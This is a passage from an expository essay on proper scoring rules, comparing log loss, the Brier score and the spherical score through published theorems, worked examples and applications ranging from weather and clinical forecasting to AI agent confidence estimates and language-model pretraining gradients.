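Another argument for log loss accepts that people have different purposes and claims that log loss protects all of them. Suppose the true probability is p and the stated one moves gradually away from it to q. The regret under the Brier score grows at the rate 2(q − p), while under log loss it grows at the rate (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The first rate is 2q(1 − q) times the second, and 2q(1 − q) is never more than one half. So at every step, the Brier regret grows at most half as fast:

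(q − p)² ≤ ½ × KL divergence

For example, if the true probability is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.1, the Brier regret is 0.16 and half the KL divergence is 0.255. A model with a small log-loss regret therefore also has a small Brier regret. The reverse isn't true. As in the earlier example of a rare event, a forecast of 0 can have a tiny Brier regret and an infinite log-loss regret.

Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove a bound of this kind for a whole class of losses on yes-or-no questions. The loss must be strictly proper and smooth, and the loss for each outcome must be a convex function of the stated probability. A forecaster who is certain and right must lose nothing, and a mistake about an event that can't happen must add no loss. The regret under any such loss is at most the KL divergence times a constant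 that depends on the loss but not on the forecast or the truth. They call log loss "universal" for this reason, and recommend it when nobody knows in advance how users will judge the forecasts.

Their general formula allows any constant above 1 for the Brier score. The sharper constant of one half comes from Pinsker's inequality, a much older result. Their paper also extends the theorem to more than two outcomes, for losses whose regret is a sum of terms, one for each outcome.

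The guarantee from log loss depends on the other loss being convex. One loss used in boosting, a method of combining many weak classifiers into a strong one, is 2√((1 − q)/q) when the event happens and 2√(q/(1 − q)) when it doesn't. It is smooth and strictly proper but not convex. If the truth is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.01, its regret is 5 times the KL divergence. With a forecast of 0.0001 it is 25 times. No constant multiple of the KL divergence bounds the regret for every forecast, so log loss gives no guarantee to an engineer who cares about what this loss measures.

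Painsky and Wornell tested the idea on 33,134 rain forecasts from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, which evaluates its forecasts with the Brier score and with a count of errors at a threshold of 0.35. The forecasts had an infinite log loss because it had sometimes rained after a forecast of zero chance of rain. They then adjusted the forecasts with a simple formula fitted to earlier data using log loss. This reduced the log loss to 0.234 and hardly changed the Bureau's own measures. The Brier score went from 0.0676 to 0.0675 and the error rate from 0.0898 to 0.0901.

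But an upper limit on the regret doesn't tell an engineer which limited model has the lowest regret. In the earlier clinic example, a model could use feature A, which identified some patients who were certainly healthy, or feature B, which divided patients into a high-risk and a low-risk group. Subtracting the loss of the model with both features gives the regret of each one-feature model:

| | Log-loss regret | Half of that, the limit on the Brier regret | Actual Brier regret |
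|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.075 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| Feature B | 0.084 | 0.042 | 0.031 |

Both models satisfy the bound. Log loss selects feature A because A has the lower limit, but feature B has the lower Brier regret. An engineer who wants the best model under the Brier score still has to train with the Brier score. Painsky and Wornell's mathematics allows for this, since each loss has its own best limited model and the best model for log loss only approximates the others.

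The theorem therefore supports log loss as insurance, because a small log-loss regret limits how badly a user can do under many other losses. When a model is too limited to make the log-loss regret small, these bounds are loose, and the choice between models can depend almost entirely on which loss is used.

### Selten's case for the Brier score

Reinhard Selten set out four axioms for a scoring rule to grade theories that predict how people behave in economic experiments. Renumbering the outcomes must not change the score, and neither must adding an outcome to which the theory gives zero probability. The rule must be strictly proper. The fourth axiom, which Selten called neutrality, requires the regret from stating p when the truth is q to equal the regret from stating q when the truth is p. He proved that only the quadratic score, which is the Brier score apart from its scale and direction,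 satisfies all four.

Log loss satisfies the first three, so the disagreement is about the last, which Selten defended on grounds of fairness. Suppose exactly one of two theories is right and nobody knows which. The regret measures how far the wrong theory is from the truth, and a fair measure shouldn't depend on which theory is wrong.

One theory gives an event a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.5. The table shows how much more the wrong theory loses than the right one in each case. A negative number means the wrong theory does better.

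| | If the event happens | If it doesn't | On average (the regret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, saying 0.1 when the truth is 0.5 | 1.609 | −0.588 | 0.511 |
| Log loss, saying 0.5 when the truth is 0.1 | −1.609 | 0.588 | 0.368 |
| Brier score, saying 0.1 when the truth is 0.5 | 0.56 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| Brier score, saying 0.5 when the truth is 0.1 | −0.56 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Swapping the theories only changes the signs of the first two columns. The averages differ because the event happens half the time in one case and a tenth of the time in the other. Under the Brier score, these changes cancel out. The spherical score isn't neutral either, but its asymmetry goes the other way. Its regret is 0.155 for saying 0.1 when the truth is 0.5, and 0.198 for saying 0.5 when the truth is 0.1.

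A defender of log loss can answer that the two mistakes are different. The regret under log loss is the average rate at which evidence builds up against the wrong theory. If the truth is 0.5, the average evidence against the theory of 0.1 reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about six observations, but if the truth is 0.1, reaching the same odds against the theory of 0.5 takes about eight. A measure that treats the two mistakes as equal leaves out this difference. Selten knew that log loss is connected to likelihood but didn't think this was enough to recommend the rule.

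McCutcheon attacks neutrality with an example that has no tiny probabilities. Two independent events, A and B, have true probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2. One forecaster says 1/2 for A, and another says 1/4 for B. According to neutrality, they are equally far from the truth. Each then adds a correct forecast for the other event and correctly says that the events are independent, so neither has made a new mistake. But if a grader treats the two events as one question with four possible answers, their regrets under the Brier score are no longer equal, at 0.0625 for the first forecaster and 0.078 for the second. Under log loss, their regrets stay at 0.131 and 0.144.

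The grouping problem from New York and Tokyo also affects the average score. The forecasters are equally wrong when the grader asks about single events but not when the grader asks about the pair, even though the Brier score satisfies neutrality within each format. Anyone who relies on the fairness argument has to say which set of outcomes is the right one for comparing the theories.

### Tiny probabilities and a "value judgment"

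Selten's other objection concerns very small probabilities. He called a scoring rule hypersensitive if two forecasts can be arbitrarily close in geometric distance while the regret from stating one when the other is true is arbitrarily large. Log loss is hypersensitive. If the true probability of an event is 0.001, a forecast of 0 is off by only 0.001, but the regret is infinite. Selten pointed out that researchers seldom have a good reason to give an event a probability of 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, yet under log loss this choice can decide which of two theories scores better.

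Selten believed that the Brier score was neutral, but he thought that choosing log loss expressed a value. Using log loss, he wrote, means treating a forecast that wrongly gives an event zero probability as "an unforgivable sin". He called this a "value judgment" and found it unacceptable.

The opposite fault is insensitivity, in which forecasts that are far apart can have almost no regret. The Brier score has neither fault if geometric distance is the measure, because its regret is the square of that distance, but the two sides disagree about whether this distance is the right measure. By this standard, stating 0.49 when the true probability is 0.5 is as large an error as stating 0 when the true probability is 0.01, and the Brier regret is 0.0001 for both. Under log loss, the first has a regret of 0.0002 and the second has infinite regret. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a study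 of prediction tournaments, finds that the Brier score penalises errors evenly across the range of true probabilities, log loss penalises them heavily near 0 and 1, and the spherical score penalises them most heavily in the middle, which might suit someone trying to detect slightly biased coins.

McCutcheon replies that a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens deserves the infinite penalty. A person who believed the event was impossible would bet against it at any odds and could lose any amount. Forecasters who avoid zero face a penalty that may be large but is finite, such as 40 bits when an event given a probability of one in a trillion happens. Small errors also have a modest average effect. Suppose a coin has a one in 100,000 chance of landing on its edge or getting lost. Someone who states this chance as one in 10 billion has a regret, or average extra loss,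 of about 0.0001, while someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5 has a regret of about 0.02.

These averages may not reassure an experimenter with limited data. If the coin lands on its edge, the forecaster who said 10⁻¹⁰ incurs 11.5 more log loss than one who said 10⁻⁵. On average, it would take more than 500 tosses for the mistake about heads to add that much loss. Selten worried about such cases, in which one surprising observation decides the comparison against the forecaster favoured by all the others.

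Some defenders of log loss think the Brier score has the unacceptable fault. Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, considers an endless series of predictions and calls a method optimal if its total loss never exceeds that of an ideal strategy by more than a fixed amount. The ideal strategy can use unlimited computation. A method that is optimal under log loss is also optimal under every loss in a broad class of proper losses, including the Brier and spherical scores. But a method can be optimal under the Brier score without being optimal under log loss.

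The failure involves events that never happen. Suppose a forecaster gives the first event a probability of 0.5 and then lowers the forecast slowly, giving the t-th event a probability of 0.5/t^0.6. None of the events happens, so a rival who always says 0 has no loss at all:

| Predictions so far | Number of events the forecasts imply | Total Brier score | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 | 1.1 | 19.5 |
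| 1,000,000 | 313 | 1.3 | 314 |

After a million predictions, the forecaster's probabilities imply 313 events, but none has occurred. The total Brier score will never reach 1.4, however long the series continues, while the total log loss grows without limit. For this reason Vovk calls log loss the "most selective" of the three and recommends it for comparing prediction methods.

He also shows how much of the difference depends on extreme forecasts. Engineers often keep a model's probabilities within limits such as 0.001 and 0.999. With any limits that exclude 0 and 1, the same methods are optimal under all the smooth losses in Vovk's class, but with those particular limits the shortfalls under log loss and the Brier score can still differ by a factor of about 500. The engineer who sets the limits also has to decide how rare an event must be before the model can stop distinguishing it from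 rarer ones.

Some people keep log loss but limit the penalty so that a wrong forecast of 0 is forgivable. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, points out that a log score is no longer proper if the grader treats every probability below 0.001 as 0.001. A forecaster who says 0 then gets the same penalty as one who says 0.0005 if the event happens, and does slightly better if it doesn't. The best report is 0 for any event with a true probability below about 0.27%, a problem the Brier score avoids because it needs no limit.

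### Bickel's comparison

Bickel compared the three scores on two practical questions and favoured the logarithmic score on both. The first was whether the scores rank people sensibly. In the Stanford exam, a student could give the correct answer a higher probability than another student did and still get a lower quadratic or spherical score. Students who gave it the same probability could also get different scores, for no reason a student would accept. Such conflicts occurred on every question in all five years. On one question, the largest conflict would have involved 28% of the class under the quadratic score and 31% under the spherical score. Switching from the logarithmic to the quadratic score would have cut the rank of a tenth of the students by at least 21% on one question.

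These figures show that students would have seen a difference between the rules, despite the high overall correlations, but not which ranking is correct. The complaint assumes that students should be ranked by the probability they gave to the correct answer, as locality requires. A teacher who wanted to reward students for knowing that two wrong answers were equally unlikely might not object. Bickel says that how much the problem matters depends on the context, and that it matters most in exams. The students answered under the logarithmic score and might have stated different probabilities under another rule.

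The second question was whether risk-averse forecasters would still be honest. A strictly proper score rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants the highest average score. A risk-averse forecaster may prefer to report probabilities closer to equal, because this reduces the difference between a good and a bad result. Bickel calculated the best reports for forecasters with one standard form of risk aversion. He rescaled the three scores so that they agreed on the value of a certain, correct forecast and on the value of a forecast of equal probabilities.

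In a wide range of cases, the logarithmic score led to the smallest departures from honesty and the spherical score to the largest. This is surprising, because only the logarithmic score can be infinitely bad. But for yes-or-no questions, the gap between being right and being wrong is smaller under the rescaled logarithmic score than under the other two for forecasts up to nearly 0.9, and larger only for more confident forecasts.

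Bickel notes that the advantage doesn't hold for every way of putting the scores on a common scale. It is also small when little is at stake. For a person with a risk tolerance of $10,000 (a measure of how large a gamble they would accept), the departure stays below 0.03 on a yes-or-no question as long as a perfect forecast pays less than about $1,000 more than an uninformative one. The result also concerns people who receive rewards. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss directly, so risk aversion can't distort the model's probabilities. Bickel's second finding therefore supports paying human forecasters by the logarithmic score, but not training a model with it.

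### Locality and symmetry conflict

Symmetry sounds like a single requirement, but there are several versions of it. Selten's version compares a mistake with its reverse. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, instead compare forecasts that overstate and understate the same quantity. Suppose the true distribution of tomorrow's temperature is a bell curve. One forecaster gets the centre right but makes the curve twice as wide, and another makes it half as wide. The regrets are:

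| | Twice as wide | Half as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.318 | 0.807 |
| Quadratic loss (the continuous form of the Brier score) | 0.066 | 0.133 |
| Spherical loss | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Continuous ranked probability loss | 0.092 | 0.046 |

Continuous ranked probability loss compares cumulative probabilities, as in the example of light and heavy rain. Quadratic loss, which is neutral in Selten's sense, treats the overconfident forecast as twice as bad as the vague one. Continuous ranked probability loss does the reverse, and only spherical loss treats the two alike. Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern in real forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and retail sales, where forecasters with wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under log loss as under continuous ranked probability loss. Anyone who wants a symmetric loss therefore has to decide which errors should count as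 equal, because that determines which loss is symmetric.

For yes-or-no questions, a loss can satisfy both locality and Selten's neutrality, since every loss is local and the Brier score is also neutral. With three or more outcomes, no strictly proper loss satisfies both, because log loss is the only local one and it isn't neutral. The choice is then whether a score should reflect only the probability given to what happened, as the evidence does, or should treat a mistake and its reverse as equally bad. Both requirements sound impartial, and neither depends on how the forecast will be used. But accepting locality means accepting an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens, and accepting neutrality means accepting that forecasting 0 when the true probability is 0.01 is no worse than forecasting 0.49 when it is 0.5.

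## The view that every loss weights some decisions above others

People often use a forecast to decide whether to act, for example by taking an umbrella, insuring a house or ordering a test. The requirements of locality and symmetry don't involve these decisions, but a theorem shows that every well-behaved proper loss for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the penalties for wrong decisions across all decision thresholds, and that these losses differ only in their weights.

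The theorem is usually named after the statistician Mark Schervish, who published it in 1989. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, also credit the 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill on grading tests.

### The cost of a single decision

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains the theorem with the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 with an umbrella and 4 without one. If it stays dry, she loses 2 by carrying the umbrella and nothing by leaving it at home. In the rain she loses at least 1 whatever she does, so only the extra losses matter to her decision. These are 3 for getting caught without an umbrella (a miss) and 2 for carrying one needlessly (a false alarm). Her expected loss is lower with the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 2/5, which is her decision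 threshold.

Levinstein calls the sum of the two losses the stakes. Dividing each loss by the stakes gives 0.6 for a miss and 0.4 for a false alarm. The same calculation works for any choice between acting and not acting. Someone with a threshold of c loses c times the stakes by acting when the event doesn't happen, and (1 − c) times the stakes by failing to act when it does. At a threshold of 0.5 the two mistakes are equally bad, and at 0.01 a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

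Suppose Alice relies on a forecast q and acts if q is above c. If the true probability is p, her expected loss is (1 − p)c if she acts and p(1 − c) if she doesn't. These differ by the distance between p and c, so a forecast on the other side of c from p adds that distance to her expected loss. A forecast on the same side as p adds nothing, even if it is far from p. For example, if the true chance of rain is 0.7 and c is below 0.41, forecasts of 0.41 and 0.99 both lead her to take the umbrella. The loss from one decision is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

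### Adding up all the decisions

Now suppose that many people with different thresholds use the same forecast, and give the decisions at each threshold c a weight w(c). If the event happens, everyone whose threshold is at or above q has failed to act, and each of them pays 1 − c. If it doesn't happen, everyone whose threshold is below q has acted needlessly, and each pays c. The weighted totals are:

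Event happens: ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, for c from q to 1

Event does not happen: ∫ c w(c) dc, for c from 0 to q

An honest forecast is best for each person, so it is also best for the total, which makes the total a proper loss. If every threshold has some weight, the loss is strictly proper, because any wrong forecast puts some people on the wrong side of their thresholds.

A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, because the first integral is then (1 − q)² and the second is q². A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives log loss, because the first integral becomes the integral of 1/c from q to 1, which is −ln q, and the second becomes the integral of 1/(1 − c) from 0 to q, which is −ln(1 − q).

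The reasoning also works in the other direction, from a loss to its weights. Take any smooth proper loss and call it L₁(q) if the event happens and L₀(q) if it doesn't. When the true probability is p, the expected loss is lowest at q = p, so its slope there is zero:

p L₁′(p) + (1 − p) L₀′(p) = 0

It follows that L₀′(p)/p and −L₁′(p)/(1 − p) have the same value, which we write as w(p). As the forecast rises past a threshold c, L₀ increases at the rate c w(c) and L₁ falls at the rate (1 − c) w(c), as in the two integrals. The weight can't be negative, because then some forecasts would have a lower expected loss than the true probability. So every smooth proper loss has a set of weights, and the weights determine the loss apart from a constant for each outcome.

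The full theorem also covers losses that jump as the forecast changes. One example is the zero-one score, which only checks whether the outcome forecast as likelier occurred, and has all its weight at a threshold of 0.5. The dome in the first section showed an honest forecaster's expected loss, and the weight at each threshold is how sharply the dome bends there.

### Two errors that the losses rank differently

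Only the relative weights affect rankings. The table compares the weight at each threshold with the weight the same loss has at 0.5.

| Decision threshold | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Brier score | Log loss | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 times | 1 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 9 times | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1/9 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 1/99 | 1 | 25 | 0.36 |

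These weights can reverse the ranking of two errors:

| | Regret under log loss | Regret under the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Saying 0.0001 when the truth is 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.0001 |
| Saying 0.6 when the truth is 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.01 |

Log loss penalizes the mistake about the rare event almost twice as much as the other mistake, while the Brier score penalizes it only about a hundredth as much as the other.

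The theorem explains the difference. The forecast of 0.0001 misleads people with thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.01. The forecast of 0.6 misleads people with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6, a range about ten times as wide, and for the same stakes each of these people loses more on average.

For example, suppose the rare event is a fire that would destroy a house worth £300,000, and insurance costs £300 a year. The owner should buy insurance if the chance of a fire is above 0.001. An owner who believes the forecast of 0.0001 doesn't buy it and is £2,700 a year worse off on average. Now suppose a gambler can pay £165,000 for a bet that returns £300,000 if a coin lands heads. The bet is worth taking if the chance of heads is above 0.55, so a gambler who believes the forecast of 0.6 takes it and loses £15,000 on average.

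The stakes are the same in both cases, because the costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to £300,000 in each. If the two decisions were equally common, the error about the coin would do more harm, as the Brier score implies. But log loss weights a threshold of 0.001 about 250 times as heavily as one of 0.55, which is reasonable if far more people insure their houses than bet £165,000 on a coin.

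### Choosing a loss to fit the decisions

Levinstein argues that the right loss for an agent depends on the decisions the agent expects to face. Alice doesn't know which choices she will have to make about the rain, but she has some idea of how likely each threshold is and how much will be at stake. The weight at a threshold is the probability of facing it multiplied by the expected stakes. The resulting loss measures how much she should expect to lose by relying on a given probability. If she thinks there is some chance, however small, of facing a decision at every threshold, the loss is strictly proper, which gives her a practical reason to prefer strictly proper losses.

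The Brier score is exactly right for someone who expects to be offered a bet that pays $2 if the event happens, at a price picked at random between $0 and $2. Log loss is roughly right when the important decisions have probability thresholds near 0 or 1. The spherical score suits someone who mostly needs to know whether the event is more likely than not.

Real decisions seldom match any of these. Levinstein points out that the difference between a 0.01 and a 0.0001 chance of a house fire affects how much insurance to buy, which is consistent with log loss, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million affects almost no decisions. Yet the weights in log loss keep growing as the threshold approaches zero. The decisions he mentions about rain, such as cancelling a picnic or buying baseball tickets in advance, have thresholds near 0.5, so something like the spherical score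 fits them better. An agent would therefore use different losses for different questions, and would give almost no weight to some, such as whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd.

The choice of scoring rule also affects which evidence is worth having. Suppose Alice gives her baseball team an even chance of winning. She can find out who is pitching, which will change her probability to either 0.75 or 0.25. Or she can take a 20% chance of learning the result, and otherwise learn nothing. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.1875 if she asks about the pitcher and 0.2 if she takes the chance, so she should ask about the pitcher. Under log loss, where lower is also better, the expected scores are about 0.56 and 0.55, so she should take the chance.

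The argument assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that neither her beliefs nor her actions affect the event, which rules out cases like the bank run. It also covers only one agent, Alice, who can compare the stakes of her decisions because they all affect her. A public forecaster has to compare the stakes of different people, such as fishermen who might drown in a storm and restaurant owners who might lose a day's takings. The number of people facing each decision is a question of fact, but weighing a drowned fisherman against lost takings is a value judgement.

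### Whether equal weights are neutral

Weighting every threshold equally is a choice, and what counts as equal depends on how the thresholds are measured. This applies even to the Brier score, which Levinstein calls the most egalitarian rule in this respect. Someone who knows nothing about the users might want equal weighting, and so might choose the Brier score as a loss that seems neutral between them.

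The Brier score gives equal weight to equal ranges of probability, while log loss gives equal weight to equal ranges of log-odds. Log loss therefore gives the same total weight to decisions in which a miss is 1 to 10 times as bad as a false alarm as it does to those in which a miss is 10 to 100 times as bad. The Brier score gives the first group five times as much weight as the second, because the first group's probability thresholds for acting run from 0.5 down to 0.09, while the second group's run only from 0.09 to 0.01. Which score seems even-handed depends on whether one compares decisions by their probability thresholds or by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm.

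What counts as equal weighting also depends on the unit of cost. So far, the costs of a miss and a false alarm have added up to 1 at every threshold. A doctor might prefer to count every missed case as 1, so that a false alarm costs c/(1 − c). Equal weights on the probability scale then give a third strictly proper loss, which is 1 − q if the event happens and −q − ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. This loss is never more than 1 when the event happens, but it is infinite for a forecast of 1 that turns out wrong. Each of these losses weights all thresholds equally by its own measure, so a forecaster who wants equal weights still has to choose among them.

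### Comparing forecasters at every threshold

To compare two forecasters without choosing any weights, Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average decision loss against the threshold. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. If one forecaster's curve is lower at every threshold, that forecaster does better under every proper loss, because a proper loss is a weighted sum of these decision losses. If the curves cross, which forecaster does better depends on the proper loss chosen.

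In the clinic example, a model could use either feature A, which identified some patients as certainly healthy, or feature B, which split patients into groups with risks of 0.68 and 0.32. The average decision costs per patient are:

| Decision threshold | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
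| 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Feature A is better for every doctor with a threshold below 0.4, feature B is better between 0.4 and 0.68, and above that they are equally good. Feature A scores better on log loss because log loss puts more weight on the low thresholds. The model with both features is at least as good as either of the others at every threshold, which is why it did best on all three scores.

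Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, applied the method to day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The curve for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration was below the Korean Space Weather Agency's at every threshold, so the US forecasts were better for any use. But the Korean agency's curve crossed Trinity College Dublin's, with the Dublin forecasts better for thresholds up to about 0.3 and the Korean ones better above 0.5. The Korean agency had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, but Dublin had the better log loss, 0.587 against infinity, because the Korean agency had given zero probability to an outcome that occurred.

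Two ways of combining probabilities can perform equally well at one decision threshold and differently at another. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) studied ways of combining two probabilities, such as two AI models' estimates of the chance that an answer is faulty. If the models have independent evidence and started from even odds, the correct method is to multiply their odds, so two estimates of 0.8 become 0.94. Averaging them gives 0.8. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, Tammet and colleagues used the combined probability to decide whether to send an answer for human review. At a threshold of 0.5, multiplying and averaging had the same loss to four decimal places, because they always led to the same decision. At a threshold of 0.2, averaging methods did worse, with an avoidable loss of 0.182 per round compared with a minimum of 0.165.

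The simulations also provide a numerical check of Schervish's theorem. Tammet and colleagues measured the area between the cost curve for averaging and the curve for the true probabilities, weighting each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)). The area was 0.0891 bits per round, the same as the regret they calculated directly from the log scores.

A person comparing two finished models can look at the whole diagram without choosing weights for the thresholds. Training requires weights because a change to the model may lower costs at some thresholds and raise them at others, and the training procedure must combine these effects into a single number to determine whether to make the change.

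### How much the weights change the results

Bickel found that the three standard scores ranked exam students almost identically. Merkle and Steyvers argue in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* that scores agree like this partly because researchers test only a few popular rules. They used a wider family of rules, in which the decision threshold c has weight c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1). Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, apart from a constant, and setting both to 0 gives log loss. Other values can concentrate the weight at high or low thresholds.

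They ranked ten people who had all forecast the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. The Brier and log-loss rankings had a correlation of only 0.15. One person who often made extreme forecasts came third under the Brier score and last under log loss. With α = 9 and β = 3, which puts most of the weight on thresholds around 0.8, the best forecaster was someone who had come sixth under the Brier score. The ranking with these parameters had a correlation of 0.81 with the Brier ranking and 0.31 with the log-loss ranking.

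With only ten people, a few confident mistakes can change such a ranking a great deal. In the second test, Merkle and Steyvers compared each of 624 people with the average of everyone's forecasts on the same questions. The average beat 519 of them under the Brier score, an example of the "wisdom of crowds". It beat only 333, just over half, under the rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which emphasises low thresholds. The events were mostly changes to the status quo, such as a new conflict or the fall of a leader. The average forecast did well when nothing changed, but it gave too little probability to the changes that did occur, a mistake this rule penalises heavily.

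Merkle and Steyvers caution that such a lopsided rule is barely strictly proper in practice, because it gives nearly the same score to any forecast between about 0.7 and 1. They also found that rankings were fairly stable once they fixed how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, as long as neither was treated as far worse than the other, and they suggest making this choice first. But the Brier score and log loss both treat the two mistakes symmetrically, and their correlation was the lowest of the three, so making this choice may not be enough when some forecasts are close to 0 or 1.

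In medicine, the relevant thresholds are sometimes known well enough to build a loss around them. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that ordinary log loss averages over a range of circumstances too broad to be clinically useful. In their method, medical experts specify how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, and give upper and lower limits for how common the condition might be where doctors will use the model. These inputs determine a range of thresholds. The method keeps the log-loss weights inside that range and sets them to zero outside it.

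Suppose the range is 0.05 to 0.3. Forecasts of 0.001 and 0.05 then get the same score whether or not the patient has the condition, because no doctor with a threshold in that range would treat the patient differently. So the score is still proper, but it isn't strictly proper. A model can be badly wrong about very low risks without any penalty, which is a problem if someone later uses it for a decision with a threshold of 0.01.

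Flores and colleagues applied this approach to predictions of which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. A common measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen patient who survives. By this measure, the predictions were better for African American patients than for white patients. But when they compared decisions at equal death rates, the predictions were consistently worse for African American patients, because the stated risks were badly calibrated for them. African American patients made up only about 10% of the public data, and about 10% of all patients died, so Flores and colleagues say the sample is too small to support general conclusions. The example does show that a measure that depends only on the order of the risks can fail to reflect errors that affect treatment.

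The same problem arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) proposes scoring an agent's estimate, at each step, of its chance of eventually succeeding. The evaluator chooses a loss from the family that Merkle and Steyvers used. One option, with α = 2 and β = 4, puts the most weight on a threshold of 0.25. The evaluator also chooses how much each step counts. By default, early steps count more, because a bad estimate there can affect everything the agent does later. In a ten-step task, the default gives the first step ten times the weight of the last.

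In a test on 201 customer-service tasks, the model Gemma 4 31B nearly always forecast its chance of success as 0.9, 0.95 or 1. Adjusting these forecasts to match how often it succeeded improved the average log score by 5.67 but changed the area under the ROC curve by only 0.01. The adjusted forecasts were barely better than forecasting the average success rate for every task. The improvement is so large partly because it was measured with the log score. The Brier score always lies between 0 and 1, so it couldn't have changed by more than 1.

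The weights made less difference in another test by Raghu and colleagues, on online shopping tasks. The agent ran out of steps on 145 of 308 tasks. Counting these as failures instead of leaving them out improved the average score for four of the five ways of measuring the agent's confidence and worsened it for the fifth. This pattern was the same under log loss, the Brier score and the lopsided rule.

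### Weights that nobody chose

Schervish's theorem shows that any regular proper loss can be read as a weighting of decisions, but not that anyone intended the weighting. A defender of log loss can say that the weights are a by-product of the mathematics, and that calling them a value judgement confuses a description of the formula with an engineer's reasons for using it.

This is a good objection to the claim that every engineer holds a view about which users matter most, but a weaker one to the claim that the choice of loss favours some users, because the choice affects them whatever the engineer's reasons. However, the weights have no effect if the model states the true probabilities, and if nobody acts on the forecasts, the users the weights describe are imaginary.

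An unintended trade-off between users occurred in Australian weather forecasting, although it came from editing the forecasts, not from a training loss. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) compares the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's automated thunderstorm forecasts with the official versions, which meteorologists had adjusted by hand, for tropical waters north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. The Bureau also issues an outlook for emergency services, which describes thunderstorms as "possible" if the chance is between about 10% and 30%. To keep the official forecasts consistent with this outlook, the meteorologists often capped their probabilities just below 30%.

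For forecasts a day ahead, the Murphy diagram shows that the official version was at least as good as the automated one at most thresholds, with a statistically significant improvement between 30% and 53%. But it was worse for anyone with a threshold between 22% and 29%. The cap spared people with higher thresholds some false alarms that people with thresholds just below 30% still got, because a forecast capped at 29% was high enough to make them act.

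## What cross-entropy pretraining treats as a serious mistake

The people harmed by each kind of error are easier to identify for a storm forecast than for a language model in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict existing text. The model predicts only the next token, and hardly anyone makes a decision that depends on a single token. But the loss still penalizes some errors more than others, and a model with limited capacity and data does most to avoid the errors with the largest penalties.

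### How one token changes the model

A language model first calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If token k comes next in the text, the log loss is therefore:

−zₖ + ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Here z₁ to zₘ are the raw scores. The slope of the second term with respect to any token's score is that token's predicted probability, and the first term subtracts 1 for the token that occurred. The gradient is therefore the predicted probability minus 1 for the observed token, and just the predicted probability for every other token.

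Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is" and the model considers three continuations:

| Token | Predicted probability | Gradient if the text says "Canberra" | Gradient if the text says "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sydney | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. If the text says "Canberra", the score for Canberra goes up and the other two go down by the same total amount, with Sydney's falling three times as far as Melbourne's. If the text wrongly says "Sydney", training raises the score for Sydney in the same way, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true.

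Over many texts, the average gradient for each token is its predicted probability minus the fraction of texts in which it comes next. Suppose 80% of texts say Canberra, 15% Sydney and 5% Melbourne, and the model predicts 60%, 30% and 10%. The average gradients are then −0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, and they reach zero only when the predictions match the percentages in the texts. At that point the model gives 15% probability to a mistake that appears in 15% of texts, and its loss would be higher if it stopped repeating the mistake.

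### What the loss counts and what it ignores

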